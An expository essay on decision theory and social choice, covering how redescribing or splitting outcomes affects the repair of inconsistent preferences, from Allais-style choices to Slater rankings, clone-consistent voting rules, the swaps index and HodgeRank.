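Johan Gustafsson's version treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting either one for sure. When reason rules out a preference between two outcomes but allows a person to have no view, Broome's version merges them, while Gustafsson's keeps them apart. The questions about the pizza toppings, the cake and the lottery are the same under both principles.

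In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects both Broome's and Gustafsson's principles. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, but someone prefers one of them anyway, chooses it whenever she can and pays extra to get it. Under either principle, her utility function must assign the two outcomes equal utility, so paying extra counts as a failure to maximize utility. Schwarz thinks she is pursuing what she wants quite effectively, and that any irrationality is in the preference itself. A repair procedure built on either principle would remove her preference to make her consistent, when the real objection is to the preference's content.

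Another principle, which Buchak draws from Dreier's work, distinguishes two outcomes whenever the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the best principle of individuation but doubt that it is easy to apply. Someone can easily say whether she minds taking the largest slice, but it is much less clear that a person facing the Allais choices could say whether she thinks of ticket 11 as yielding two different kinds of nothing. Even if she admits that she would regret gambling, regret could affect her choice in several ways. A repair procedure that uses this principle would need to ask directly about the finer outcomes, because inferring them from the suspect choices would bring back the triviality argument.

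### Changing the rule instead of the outcomes

Buchak's response to Allais leaves the outcomes as sums of money and changes how a person combines them. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that how much a prize adds to a gamble's value can depend on the whole gamble. A cautious person may value a 20% chance of a million dollars more than twice as much as a 10% chance. Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each further gain in utility multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and r is a function describing the person's attitude to risk.

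With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the sure million is worth 1. The gamble against it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the person takes the million. In the second choice, the safer option is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the riskier one 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the person takes the riskier one. Both choices match what Allais said, without treating "nothing" as a different outcome in one of them. If Buchak is right, a procedure that edits one of the choices to restore independence is correcting something that isn't a mistake, and it should instead fit r along with the utilities.

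Buchak also objects to "global redescriptions", which put features of the whole gamble into each outcome. One reason is that they multiply beliefs and desires. Another is that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, and an outcome such as "$1 million by way of this gamble" mixes the means with the end.

Pettigrew answers both points with a more restricted redescription. Each outcome still includes the act that led to it, but its utility must equal that of getting the same prize for certain, multiplied by a factor that the risk function determines. In the gamble against the sure million, the factor for the $5 million prize is r(0.10)/0.10 = 0.1, so winning it there has a utility of 0.2 rather than 2. Ordinary expected utility over these outcomes reproduces Buchak's ranking of the gambles, and the probabilities are again unique. As for means and ends, people care how outcomes come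 about. In an example from Bernard Williams, someone must choose between killing one prisoner and letting others shoot a whole group, including that one. It isn't irrational to think a death is worse if you caused it.

The reply shows that redescription need not be empty, and also that the Allais choices alone can't determine what the person values. One redescription makes getting nothing very bad when the person has passed up a sure thing. Pettigrew's keeps the value of nothing at 0 and makes $5 million less valuable when it comes from a gamble. A procedure that has to predict other choices needs some further reason to pick one of these redescriptions.

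### Can regret or disappointment do the work?

Baccelli and Mongin ask what happens when someone works out a redescription as a theory. In the usual explanation of Allais's example, a person who gambles and draws ticket 11 regrets passing up the million. If so, a person who took the safe option and draws one of tickets 1 to 10 should regret missing $5 million, but the usual explanation leaves this regret out.

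Including every regret undermines the explanation. Regret compares what a ticket paid with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. On tickets 1 to 10, the safer option falls short by u(5) − u(1) in both choices. On ticket 11, the riskier option falls short by u(1) − u(0) in both. The remaining tickets involve no regret. A person who tries to keep the largest possible regret small will therefore play safe both times or take the risk both times, and more elaborate versions of regret theory mostly give the same result. (One exception assumes that the two options depend on separate draws.)

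Disappointment depends on how the result compares with what the same option might have paid on other tickets. The average prize is $1.39 million in the first gamble and $0.5 million in the second, so drawing nothing is more disappointing in the first. A very cautious person who dislikes disappointment will then choose as Allais predicted. But disappointment on ticket 11 depends on what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and under the axiom at stake, a payment common to both options should make no difference. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory can save the axiom or explain the choices, but not both.

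A defender of redescription can answer that the axiom still holds for outcomes that include the disappointment. That is correct, but the two options then no longer share an outcome on tickets 12 to 100, so the axiom does not constrain the Allais choices.

Baccelli and Mongin find one redescription that works fairly well. Daniel Ellsberg's problem involves an urn with one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse. The redescription separates uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. Suppose the four possible fillings are equally likely, and the person scores a bet by taking the square root of its chance of winning under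 each filling and averaging the results. Red then scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80, so one formula produces both preferences. The outcomes are still sums of money, and the redescription applies mainly to the states of the world.

They advise that a repair procedure accept a redescription only as part of a theory that also covers other choices. Otherwise, somebody has to decide openly whether to give up the axiom or change the choice.

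Schwarz thinks much of this dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict demand, so they define utility over goods and money and count behaviour that doesn't fit the theory as a violation. Philosophers often want a general account of how to pursue goals, so they need outcomes to include everything the person cares about. An outcome could be a complete possible world or, as David Lewis proposed using Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, a proposition that fixes how good things are by the person's own standards. On this view, redescribing outcomes is not suspicious, because a list of sums of money was never a full description. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits this theory, because someone's only aim could be to behave in exactly that way.

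That is a reasonable view of what utility means, but a repair procedure still has to tell a misdescribed goal from a mistake, which is the hardest part of its job. We could describe the gambling addict who loses money through cyclic preferences as valuing each bet for its own sake, but he cares about keeping his money, which counts against that description. The procedure needs this kind of evidence, from outside the conflicting choices. Economists face a similar decision when they classify some features of a choice as mere framing.

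### When the description changes what people notice

Instead of adding details to the outcomes, a theory can describe how people attend to some of their properties and ignore others. In the model that Dietrich and List (2010) set out in *Where do preferences come from?*, each option has a set of properties, and only the "motivationally salient" ones affect preferences at a given moment. If M is the set of salient properties, then

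x is at least as good as y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

The relation ≥ ranks bundles of properties and stays fixed while M changes.

In their example, a cake may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The person ranks the bundle "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither property. When only sweetness is salient, the person prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When health is salient, whether or not sweetness is too, they prefer the healthy one. Someone who collected answers in both conditions would find a contradiction, although the person's ranking of properties never changed.

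Dietrich and List show that two conditions characterize such preferences. Options with the same salient properties must be equally good, and making a new property salient must not affect the preference between two options that both lack it. The result also assumes that if two sets of properties can each be salient, so can their overlap. The model makes no predictions without a hypothesis about which properties are salient when. For example, the hypothesis that at most three properties can be salient at once implies that a person can sort options into at most eight levels of preference.

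In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List distinguish two ways the setting can matter. It can change which properties are salient, which may be what happens in framing effects, or the person can care about a property that depends on the setting, as the polite guest does. This distinction is a reason to leave the guest's preferences alone but correct the cake buyer's. A repair procedure can do this by working out what the buyer would prefer when considering both sweetness and health, though someone still has to decide which properties the buyer ought to consider.

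The model fits some framing effects better than others. "200 saved" and "400 dead" are true of the same results of the disease programme, so the model must treat them as different properties even though no option could have one without the other. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, points out that an outcome may then no longer determine its list of properties. Choices alone also don't reveal which properties are salient. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a preference for red cups predicts the same choice as a preference for the taste of coffee.

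Background knowledge about how properties relate can also change the result. In *An Ontological Modelling of Reason-Based Preferences*, Porello adds an ontology, which is a set of statements about how concepts are connected. An option's score is the sum of the weights of all the concepts that its known properties imply. If a buyer gives a weight of 1 to "home-made" and 3 to "home-made and fresh", a cake known only to be home-made scores 1. If the ontology includes the statement that everything home-made is fresh, the same cake scores 4, even though the buyer's weights haven't changed. If two concepts are equivalent in the ontology, no choice of weights can express a preference between them.

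### From preferences over worlds to preferences over descriptions

A description often covers several possibilities, and a ranking of the possibilities doesn't by itself rank the descriptions. In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, Chang (2026) studies lifting rules, which derive a ranking of descriptions from a ranking of possibilities. In the disease problem, everyone ranks the results by the number of people saved. The certain option leads to the middle result, and the gamble leads to the best or the worst. Someone who compares the options by their best results prefers the gamble, while someone who compares them by their worst results prefers the certain option. Chang suggests that talk of deaths prompts people to compare the best results, and talk of survivors prompts them to compare the worst.

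This explanation leaves out probabilities, so it would predict the same choices even if the gamble had a 99% chance of saving everyone. It also doesn't explain why each wording should prompt a particular comparison.

Chang's main result about framing, which doesn't depend on that story, is that a change of lifting rule can never be reduced to a change in the ranking of possibilities, provided the rules agree with that ranking whenever each description covers a single possibility. Preferences between such descriptions reveal the ranking directly, so a new ranking that reproduced the new rule's effects everywhere would have to match the old ranking on every pair. The rankings would then be identical, and so would the rules, which contradicts the assumption that the rule changed. A repair procedure that attributes a framing effect to the person's ranking may therefore alter a ranking that had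 nothing wrong with it.

Lifting also explains why merging outcomes is hard. If the traveller prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to Milan, comparing the best cities puts Italy above France, and comparing the worst puts France above Italy. A rule that requires every city in one country to beat every city in the other ranks neither country above the other.

Some lifting rules create inconsistencies. Chang's list includes rules that compare two descriptions by counting the pairs of possibilities in which each one comes out better. Suppose the traveller has a coherent ranking of nine cities, from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best. Italy has cities 2, 4 and 9, France has 1, 6 and 8, and Portugal has 3, 5 and 7. If one country ranks above another whenever its city is better in most of the nine possible pairings, then Italy beats France, France beats Portugal and Portugal beats Italy, each by five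 pairings to four. This is the cycle the traveller started with. Repairing it at the level of countries would overrule one of the three preferences, even though the ranking of cities contains no mistake.

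## Does breaking preference cycles with the fewest changes depend on how outcomes are divided?

The traveller who prefers Italy to France, France to Portugal and Portugal to Italy may have no further reason that a finer description would reveal. Getting a ranking then means overruling at least one of the three preferences, and minimal-edit repair takes the cautious policy of overruling as few as possible. But it counts comparisons, and dividing an outcome into parts changes how many there are.

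### Finding the nearest ranking

niplav's search for the nearest ranking treats preferences as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, with each arrow running from a preferred outcome to a less preferred one. A pair of arrows in opposite directions stands for indifference, and a missing arrow means that the person can't compare the two outcomes. A strict ranking has exactly one arrow between every two outcomes and no cycles. Each edit adds or deletes one arrow, so reversing an arrow takes two.

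A two-stage method gives the same results, as niplav proves. It first finds a smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, called a minimum feedback arc set, and then lists every ranking that agrees with the remaining arrows. If several sets are equally small, it does this for each of them. Any one of the traveller's three arrows is a minimum feedback arc set, and the other two determine a full ranking.

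If the person has a strict preference between every two outcomes, the graph is a tournament, as in a competition where each player meets every other player once. Slater's problem is to find a ranking that reverses the fewest arrows in a tournament, and the outcomes that come top in at least one such ranking are the Slater winners. Social choice theorists usually apply this method to majority votes. *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026) extends it to comparisons that include ties and applies it to faculty hiring networks.

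Checking every ranking soon becomes impractical, since three outcomes have 6 rankings and ten have 3,628,800. There is probably no fast method. Conitzer (2006), in *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates*, proved that Slater's problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that have no known fast method. *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) credits Alon with a proof from the same year. Minimal-edit repair is at least as hard, because a fast program for it would solve every case of Slater's problem too. Deciding whether a particular outcome is a Slater winner is also hard. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) places that question among the hardest that a computer could answer quickly if it could send one batch of queries to a machine that solves NP problems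 instantly.

A graph often has more than one nearest ranking. niplav generated every directed graph with up to five outcomes and counted the nearest rankings of each. The average was 2.6 for three outcomes, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. Only 28% of the graphs with three outcomes and 10% of those with five had a single nearest ranking.

These numbers come mainly from pairs without a strict preference, not from cycles. If a pair has no arrow, or has one in each direction, either order takes one edit, so every such pair can add answers. In a graph with no arrows, all the rankings tie. Fewer than one in a thousand of the graphs with five outcomes have a strict preference for every pair. With three outcomes, there are eight ways to state strict preferences for all the pairs. Six are already rankings and the other two are cycles with three repairs each, which gives an average of 1.5. Someone who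 states a strict preference for every pair will therefore usually leave fewer ties to break than the averages suggest.

### Splitting one outcome of a cycle

The traveller prefers Italy to France, France to Portugal and Portugal to Italy. Splitting Italy into Rome and Florence puts Portugal first, because the procedure then counts each preference involving Italy twice. Splitting France or Portugal also breaks the three-way tie, but each split puts a different country first.

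The table gives the number of preferences each repair reverses when two parts replace one outcome and each part compares with the other outcomes exactly as the original outcome did.

| Outcomes | Reverse A over B | Reverse B over C | Reverse C over A | Cheapest ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None split | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| B split | 2 | 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| A split | 2 | 1 | 2 | C, A, B |
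| C split | 1 | 2 | 2 | B, C, A |

(The order of the two parts is left out. If the traveller has no preference between them, the procedure returns both orders.)

Splitting one of the three outcomes puts the outcome preferred to it first and the split outcome second, so any of the three can be made to come first. If Italy is preferred to France, for example, a travel agent who wants to sell Italian holidays could list more places in France.

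In general, if A, B and C have a, b and c parts, reversing the preference for A over B takes a × b reversals, and reversing the other two preferences takes b × c and c × a. The procedure therefore reverses the preference between the two outcomes with the fewest parts. Dividing all three outcomes in two makes every product 4 and restores the tie among the three orders, though it also adds tied rankings that separate the parts of an outcome. But a rule that every outcome should have the same number of parts needs a way to count an outcome's parts, and the comparisons don't provide one.

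How outcomes are divided can change the result even without the original tie. If B has two parts and the others have one, A alone comes first. If we then split A into three parts, reversing C over A takes 3 changes, while reversing B over C takes only 2, so C comes first instead.

Recording how strong the preferences are does not help either. Suppose the preference for A over B has a weight of 4, B over C has 3 and C over A has 2, and the procedure picks the repair that overrules the least total weight. It reverses C over A and returns the ranking A, B, C. If A is split in two and each part keeps the original weights, reversing A over B overrules a weight of 8, reversing C over A overrules 4 and reversing B over C still overrules 3, so the procedure returns C, A, B. The outcome that was last is now first, although none of the preferences has changed direction or strength.

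Breaking cycles with the fewest changes clearly fails the redescribe-and-repair test here. Repairing and then splitting puts both parts of A first, while splitting and then repairing puts C first. The rule for carrying preferences over to the parts doesn't cause the failure, because each part inherits the comparisons of the whole.

Splitting outcomes can change the order only among outcomes connected by cycles. niplav proves that if the person prefers every outcome in one group to every outcome outside it, the repair keeps that group on top. If the traveller prefers all three countries to a week at the office, no division of Italy, France or Portugal can make the office rank first.

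In an earlier draft of *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav allowed only arrows to change, so that the repair stays "firmly inside the agent's ontology", and suggested running the repair again if an outcome later splits or merges. Rerunning it after a split changes nothing if an earlier repair has already made the preferences consistent, because they contain no cycle. The final ranking therefore depends on whether the person first ran the repair before or after dividing Italy into cities.

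### Clones and elections

Voting theorists have studied the same problem since at least 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman described how he became treasurer of his class at age 12 (retold in Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, *Cloning in Elections*, 2011). His opponent was a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman called a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Elkind and colleagues define cloning as replacing one candidate with several. Each voter ranks the new candidates against the rest exactly as they ranked the original, but can rank the clones among themselves in any order. This applies the natural rule for splitting outcomes to a whole electorate. One person's comparisons can contain clones in a similar sense, if several outcomes compare in the same way with everything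 outside their group.

Michelle lost votes to her clone, but cloning can also help a candidate. In another of Elkind and colleagues' examples, a website asks people to vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, and the rest have the reverse ranking. Nikon wins because everyone votes for it. If the site lists two similar Sony models, the Sony supporters vote for both, and one of the Sony models wins with votes from 60% of people.

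A voting rule satisfies independence of clones if removing one of a group of clones changes neither whether a member of the group wins nor whether any given candidate outside it wins. Few rules satisfy this, but the single transferable vote does. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each voter's next choice.

Composition consistency, which Laffond and colleagues introduced in 1996, is more demanding. It requires a rule to choose the same winners in two steps as it does when applied to all the candidates at once. The first step applies the rule to the groups of clones, treating each group as a single candidate, and the second applies it within each winning group.

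An example from Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, shows the difference. Twelve voters rank a₁, a₂, b and c, where a₁ and a₂ are clones:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁, a₂, b, c |
| 2 | a₂, a₁, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a₂, a₁ |
| 3 | c, a₂, a₁, b |

Under the single transferable vote, a₂ has the fewest first places and is eliminated first. Next c is eliminated, and a₁ beats b by eight votes to four. The group also wins if the clones are treated as one candidate, so independence of clones holds. But nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁, so a vote within the group would elect a₂, and the single transferable vote therefore fails composition consistency.

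The table of split outcomes proves that Slater's rule fails both conditions. With three outcomes, A, B and C are all Slater winners, but after B is split, only A wins. C no longer wins because of a clone of B, and neither part of B wins even though B did.

*Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* shows that for any Slater winner, there is a best ranking that puts it on top and keeps every group of clones together. Conitzer uses groups of similar candidates to break the search into smaller problems, which sometimes makes it much faster. The search can move a group as a single block, but it has to weight the block in proportion to its size, which is why the group's size affects the result.

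### Deciding between groups first

Berker and colleagues base a remedy on the definition of composition consistency. Their method works with any voting rule that treats all candidates alike. It groups the clones, applies the rule to the groups, and then applies it to the members of the winning group, repeating this if that group contains smaller groups. The number of clones in a group then no longer affects which group wins.

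The hard part is choosing which groups to use, because they can overlap. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, d and another ranks d, c, a, b. Then c and d form a group of clones, and so do a, b and c. The method stores all the groups in a tree. Here it combines a and b into one item, then places that item, c and d in a sequence that the first voter ranks forwards and the second backwards. In such a sequence, comparing an earlier item with a later one gives the same result for every pair, so the method applies the rule only to the first two. If the earlier item wins, the method keeps the first item in the sequence. If the later one wins, it keeps the last, and if they tie, it keeps them all.

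The modified rule satisfies composition consistency and gives the same result as the original when there are no clones. If the original treats voters equally, elects any candidate who beats every other head to head, or runs quickly, the modified rule does too. But it can lose the guarantee that a winner who rises in a voter's ranking will still win, since the new ranking may change which candidates are clones.

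The method adapts an earlier algorithm for tournaments, so the same idea also works for one person's comparisons. In the weighted cycle, both parts of A compare in the same way with B and C. Treating the two parts as one outcome restores the weights of 4, 3 and 2, and A wins however many parts it has. The part the person prefers then takes first place.

This gives a choice, but a repair procedure usually has to return a full ranking, and Berker and colleagues show that no rule that returns rankings and treats all voters alike can be composition-consistent. Two voters with opposite rankings show why. One ranks a, b, c and the other ranks c, b, a, so a and b are clones, and so are b and c. A rule that favours neither voter and no candidate must return a tie in any contest between two groups. Grouping a with b therefore gives the rankings with c first or last, while grouping b with c gives the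 rankings with a first or last. The ranking b, a, c is only in the first set, so the rule's output can't match both.

Letting a chosen voter break ties avoids this conflict. A version of Ranked Pairs, a rule that accepts majority preferences from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle, does this and is composition-consistent. Having an odd number of voters also avoids the conflict, because no two candidates tie. A single person with a strict preference between every two outcomes has no ties either, and can decide between groups and then within them without the conflict. It arises again for someone who is indifferent between three outcomes, unless the procedure can return a ranking with ties.

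In practice, the parts of an outcome are seldom exact clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives two measures of how far two candidates are from being clones: the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other, and the average number of swaps between neighbouring candidates needed per voter to bring them together. The two measures can diverge. If nine of ten voters rank two of 100 candidates side by side and the tenth ranks them first and last, the pair scores 0.1 on the first measure and 9.8 on the second.

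Delemazure proves that, in elections with four or more candidates, none of the main voting rules that are independent of exact clones is also independent of approximate clones, however close to exact the clones are. This is a worst-case result. In votes from Scottish local elections, small deliberation experiments and figure skating contests, the closer two near-clones were to being exact clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the result.

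A small change is enough to produce the worst case in the weighted cycle. Suppose the traveller's preference for Portugal has a strength of 2 over Rome and 2.1 over Florence, with everything else unchanged. If the procedure groups only outcomes with identical comparisons, it treats the two cities as unrelated. The two preferences for Portugal then have a combined strength of 4.1, so the procedure instead overrules the preference for France over Portugal, which has a strength of 3, and ranks Portugal first instead of Italy. The procedure could also group near-clones, but someone would have to decide how similar they must be, and the ranking would change at that threshold.

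### Dividing the weight of a comparison

Instead of grouping the parts, a procedure can divide each comparison among them. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* does this when an agent's list of outcomes changes. Each old outcome a passes to one or more new outcomes x, with a coefficient c(a,x) for how much of a turned out to be x. The weight of the preference for x over y in the new list is

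w*(x,y) = Σ c(a,x) × c(b,y) × w(a,b),

where the sum covers all the old comparisons.

If A is split into two parts with a share of one half each, each part is preferred to B with a weight of 2, and C is preferred to each part with a weight of 1. The total weights of the three reversals are still 4, 3 and 2, so the procedure returns A, B, C, as it did before the split.

This works for any positive shares that add up to one. Given any ranking of the new outcomes, we can draw one part of each old outcome at random, with probabilities equal to the shares. The order of the drawn parts gives a ranking of the old outcomes. Averaged over all draws, this ranking requires the same total change as the new one. The average can't be lower than the smallest total change that any ranking of the old outcomes requires, so splitting can't make the repair smaller. Keeping the parts of each old outcome together,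 in the best old order, achieves that minimum.

The repair has to use the weights. niplav suggests one could also drop them and apply the unweighted procedure, but then each part's comparison would count as a full one, and splitting would again affect the result.

The exact shares make no difference when an outcome is simply divided, but they matter in other cases, such as when a new list cuts across the old one. Suppose the agency replaces the three countries with "Alps", "France" and "coast". Portugal counts as coast, and Italy is divided between the Alps and the coast, with share s going to the Alps. With the weights of 4, 3 and 2, ranking the Alps first, France second and the coast last overrules a total weight of 4 − 2s. Ranking the coast first, the Alps second and France last overrules 3, and every other order overrules more weight than at least one of these two. The Alps therefore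 come first if s is 0.6, when the first order overrules 2.8, but the coast comes first if s is 0.4, when that order overrules 3.2.

The shares can also add up to less than one, which niplav allows when a concept turns out to be partly confused. If the two parts of B get a quarter each, reversing A over B counts as 2 changes, reversing B over C as 1.5 and reversing C over A as 2. C now comes first because only half of B is counted.

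Finally, fixed shares protect the ranking from later splits by treating the first list as the right one, so the shares depend on which list came first. Someone who starts with Italy and later divides it into Rome and Florence gives each city half of Italy's weight. Someone with the same opinions who starts with the two cities gives each full weight. If the second person later merges the cities, and each city's weight carries over to Italy with a coefficient of 1, the formula adds the weights. The preference for Italy over France then has a weight of 8, and the preference for Portugal over Italy has a weight of 4. As a result, the second person's repair ranks Portugal first, while the first person's ranks Italy first.

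### Counting options or counting choices

Economists often observe what people choose from a menu instead of asking them to compare pairs. Apesteguia and Ballester's count of better options passed over, the swaps index, applies to such choices. If f(M,a) is the share of observations in which the person chose a from menu M, the index is

minimum over rankings P of Σ f(M,a) × (number of options in M that P ranks above a).

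The ranking that achieves the minimum is their estimate of the person's preferences. This amounts to minimal-edit repair with weights. Each choice becomes a set of comparisons between the chosen option and every other option on the menu, and the best ranking is the one for which the contradicted comparisons have the smallest total weight.

An older index by Houtman and Maks (1985) is the smallest share of observations that must be discarded for some ranking to explain the rest. The index counts a choice the same whether it passes over one better option or five.

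The difference matters when an option on a menu is split. Suppose the traveller makes nine choices, each between two countries, and picks Italy over France four times, France over Portugal three times, and Portugal over Italy twice. Both indices favour the order Italy, France, Portugal, which conflicts only with the two choices of Portugal over Italy.

The same nine choices can also be described by city. In two of the four choices between Italy and France, both Rome and Florence were available, and the traveller took Rome. In the other two, Florence was the only Italian city available, and the traveller took it. Both cities were available in every choice between Italy and Portugal. The order Rome, Florence, France, Portugal still conflicts with only the two choices of Portugal, but in each of these the traveller now passed over two higher-ranked options, for a total of 4. The order Portugal,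 Rome, Florence, France conflicts with the three choices of France, and in each of these the traveller passed over one higher-ranked option, for a total of 3. The swaps index therefore moves Portugal from last to first. Houtman and Maks's index still discards two choices instead of three, so it keeps Italy on top.

Apesteguia and Ballester state the difference between the swaps index and Houtman and Maks's index as an axiom. Suppose someone chooses *a* from a large menu that divides into two smaller menus with only *a* in common. Under the swaps index, a small number of such choices adds as much inconsistency as choosing *a* from each of the smaller menus would add in total. Under Houtman and Maks's index, it adds only the larger of those two amounts. They defend addition because economists usually base welfare judgments on comparisons between pairs. But addition has this advantage only if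 Rome and Florence are two separate losses to someone who passes over both. If they are one Italian holiday under two names, the larger amount is more accurate.

Splitting an option can also affect Houtman and Maks's index. The index ignores how many options a menu contains, but it counts choices, and a finer list of options can lead to more choices. If a survey asks about every pair of options separately, splitting Italy into two cities doubles the number of questions about Italy. The traveller then chooses an Italian city over France eight times, France over Portugal three times and Portugal over an Italian city four times. The repair that discards the fewest choices removes the three of France over Portugal, and Portugal comes first under both indices.

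Ignoring the number of options also has a drawback. Apesteguia and Ballester apply the indices to an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 each chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Seventy were consistent. The two indices ranked the rest in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.97, but they disagreed about some people. Removing every inconsistency requires discarding two of subject 119's choices and three of subject 60's, so Houtman and Maks's index rates subject 119 as more rational. The swaps index rates subject 60 as more rational, with a score of 3/11 against 5/11, because subject 119 passed over more options that were better. The size of that difference depends partly on the experimenters, who could have offered the goods in smaller units and so included more bundles that were better than the chosen one.

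The problem disappears for some kinds of error. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers a person's true ranking if, for every two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse across the menus that contain both. Several standard models of mistakes satisfy this condition, including models in which people occasionally overlook their favourite option. The combined comparisons then contain no cycle, so there is no tie or close contest whose result could change when an option is split. If the condition holds for both the coarse list and the fine one, the two lists lead to compatible rankings. The traveller's choices violate the condition, since no ranking fits the choice made most often from each pair.

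An analyst who knows that Rome and Florence are parts of one option can use a version of the swaps index that gives some passed-over options more weight than others. Giving each Italian city a weight of one half lowers the total for the order Rome, Florence, France, Portugal back to 2 and puts Italy first again. This version satisfies every axiom of the swaps index except neutrality, which requires that the names of the options make no difference. The analyst has to supply these weights, because the nine choices don't show that two of the names belong to one country.

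*The swaps index for consumer choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) extends the index to shoppers who can buy any quantity of each good. Such a shopper always passes over infinitely many bundles, so an analyst can no longer count the better options. The analyst must instead measure the size of a set of bundles, and the same set can have different sizes depending on whether petrol is measured by volume or by the distance it will take a car.

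## Does fitting a utility function depend on which outcomes are listed?

Minimal-edit repair depends on how outcomes are divided because it counts comparisons. Utility fitting instead gives each outcome a number, but listing an outcome twice can still reverse the order of the other outcomes, even though both copies get the same number.

### Least-squares fitting

HodgeRank takes as input how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 2. These margins could be the dollars the person would pay to swap the less preferred outcome in each pair for the other. HodgeRank fits utilities to the margins by least squares. Below, Y(i,j) is the margin of i over j.

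When the person has compared every pair, the utility of an outcome is its average margin against everything on the list, including a margin of zero against itself. A wins by 3 and loses by 2, so its utility is (3 − 2)/3, or 1/3. C wins by 2 and loses by 2, which gives 0. B loses by 3 and wins by 2, which gives −1/3.

Jiang and colleagues show that if the margins come from voters who each rank all the candidates, this average puts the candidates in the same order as the Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot.

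The utilities put A ahead of B by 2/3 instead of 3, which leaves 7/3 unexplained. They also leave 7/3 unexplained for B over C and for C over A, so the remainder is a pure cycle. Jiang and colleagues measure the size of the cycle by comparing sums of squares. Here the squared margins add up to 17 and the squared remainders to 49/3, so the cycle accounts for 96% of the sum of squares and the fitted ranking deserves little trust.

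HodgeRank also doesn't minimize the number of preferences it contradicts. Its order here is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three stated preferences, while a minimal edit would contradict one. HodgeRank's main practical advantage is speed. A computer can solve a least-squares problem quickly even for a long list, whereas finding a minimal edit is NP-hard. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) describes a variant that ranked 17,770 films from about 100 million ratings by Netflix viewers.

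If C is listed as two equal outcomes, each with the same margins as before, A's average becomes (3 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1/4 and B's becomes (−3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1/4, so the whole ranking reverses. The table shows the effect of listing any one outcome twice.

| Listed twice | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | A, C, B |
| A | 1/4 | −1 | 1/2 | C, A, B |
| B | 1 | −1/4 | −1/2 | A, B, C |
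| C | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | B, C, A |

As with minimal-edit repair, the outcome preferred to the duplicated one moves to the top, and the duplicated one comes second.

### Why a copy changes the order

The direct comparison puts A ahead of B by 3. In the indirect comparison through C, A loses to C by 2 and C loses to B by 2, which puts A behind B by 4. Least squares averages the two comparisons and gives the indirect one half the weight, because it has two steps. This puts A ahead by (3 − 4/2)/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. A second copy of C adds another indirect comparison, and the average becomes (3 − 4/2 − 4/2)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = −1/2, which puts A behind B. The copy contains no new information, but least squares counts it as more evidence against A.

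The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let m(k) be the share of the list taken up by copies of outcome k. Since each utility is an average margin,

u(i) − u(j) = Σ m(k) × [Y(i,k) − Y(j,k)].

Y(k,j) is the same as −Y(j,k), and the shares add up to 1. We can therefore add Y(i,j) outside the sum and its opposite, Y(j,i), inside:

u(i) − u(j) = Y(i,j) + Σ m(k) × [Y(i,k) + Y(k,j) + Y(j,i)].

The bracket is the total margin around the triangle from i to k to j and back to i. Jiang and colleagues compare it to currency trading, where a trader who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars should end up with the original sum. If every bracket is zero, the fitted gap equals the stated margin whichever outcomes are listed.

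In the example, the bracket for A and B through C is −2 − 2 − 3 = −7, so the gap between A and B is 3 − 7m(C), which changes sign when C's share passes 3/7. Similarly, B stays ahead of C only while A's share is below 2/7, and C stays ahead of A only while B's share is below 2/7. Varying the number of copies can produce any of the six possible rankings.

In the formula, the shares can't move a gap further from the stated margin than the largest bracket for that pair. If the margin is larger than every bracket for the pair, no number of copies can reverse the comparison. A researcher can check this before deciding how finely to divide the outcomes.

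A nonzero bracket doesn't require a cycle of preferences. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 5, and A to C by 1. They rank A first, B second and C third, but the margins don't add up. HodgeRank gives B a utility of 4/3 and A only 2/3, because B beats C by so much. A's utility minus B's is 1 − 5m(C), so A comes first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the list.

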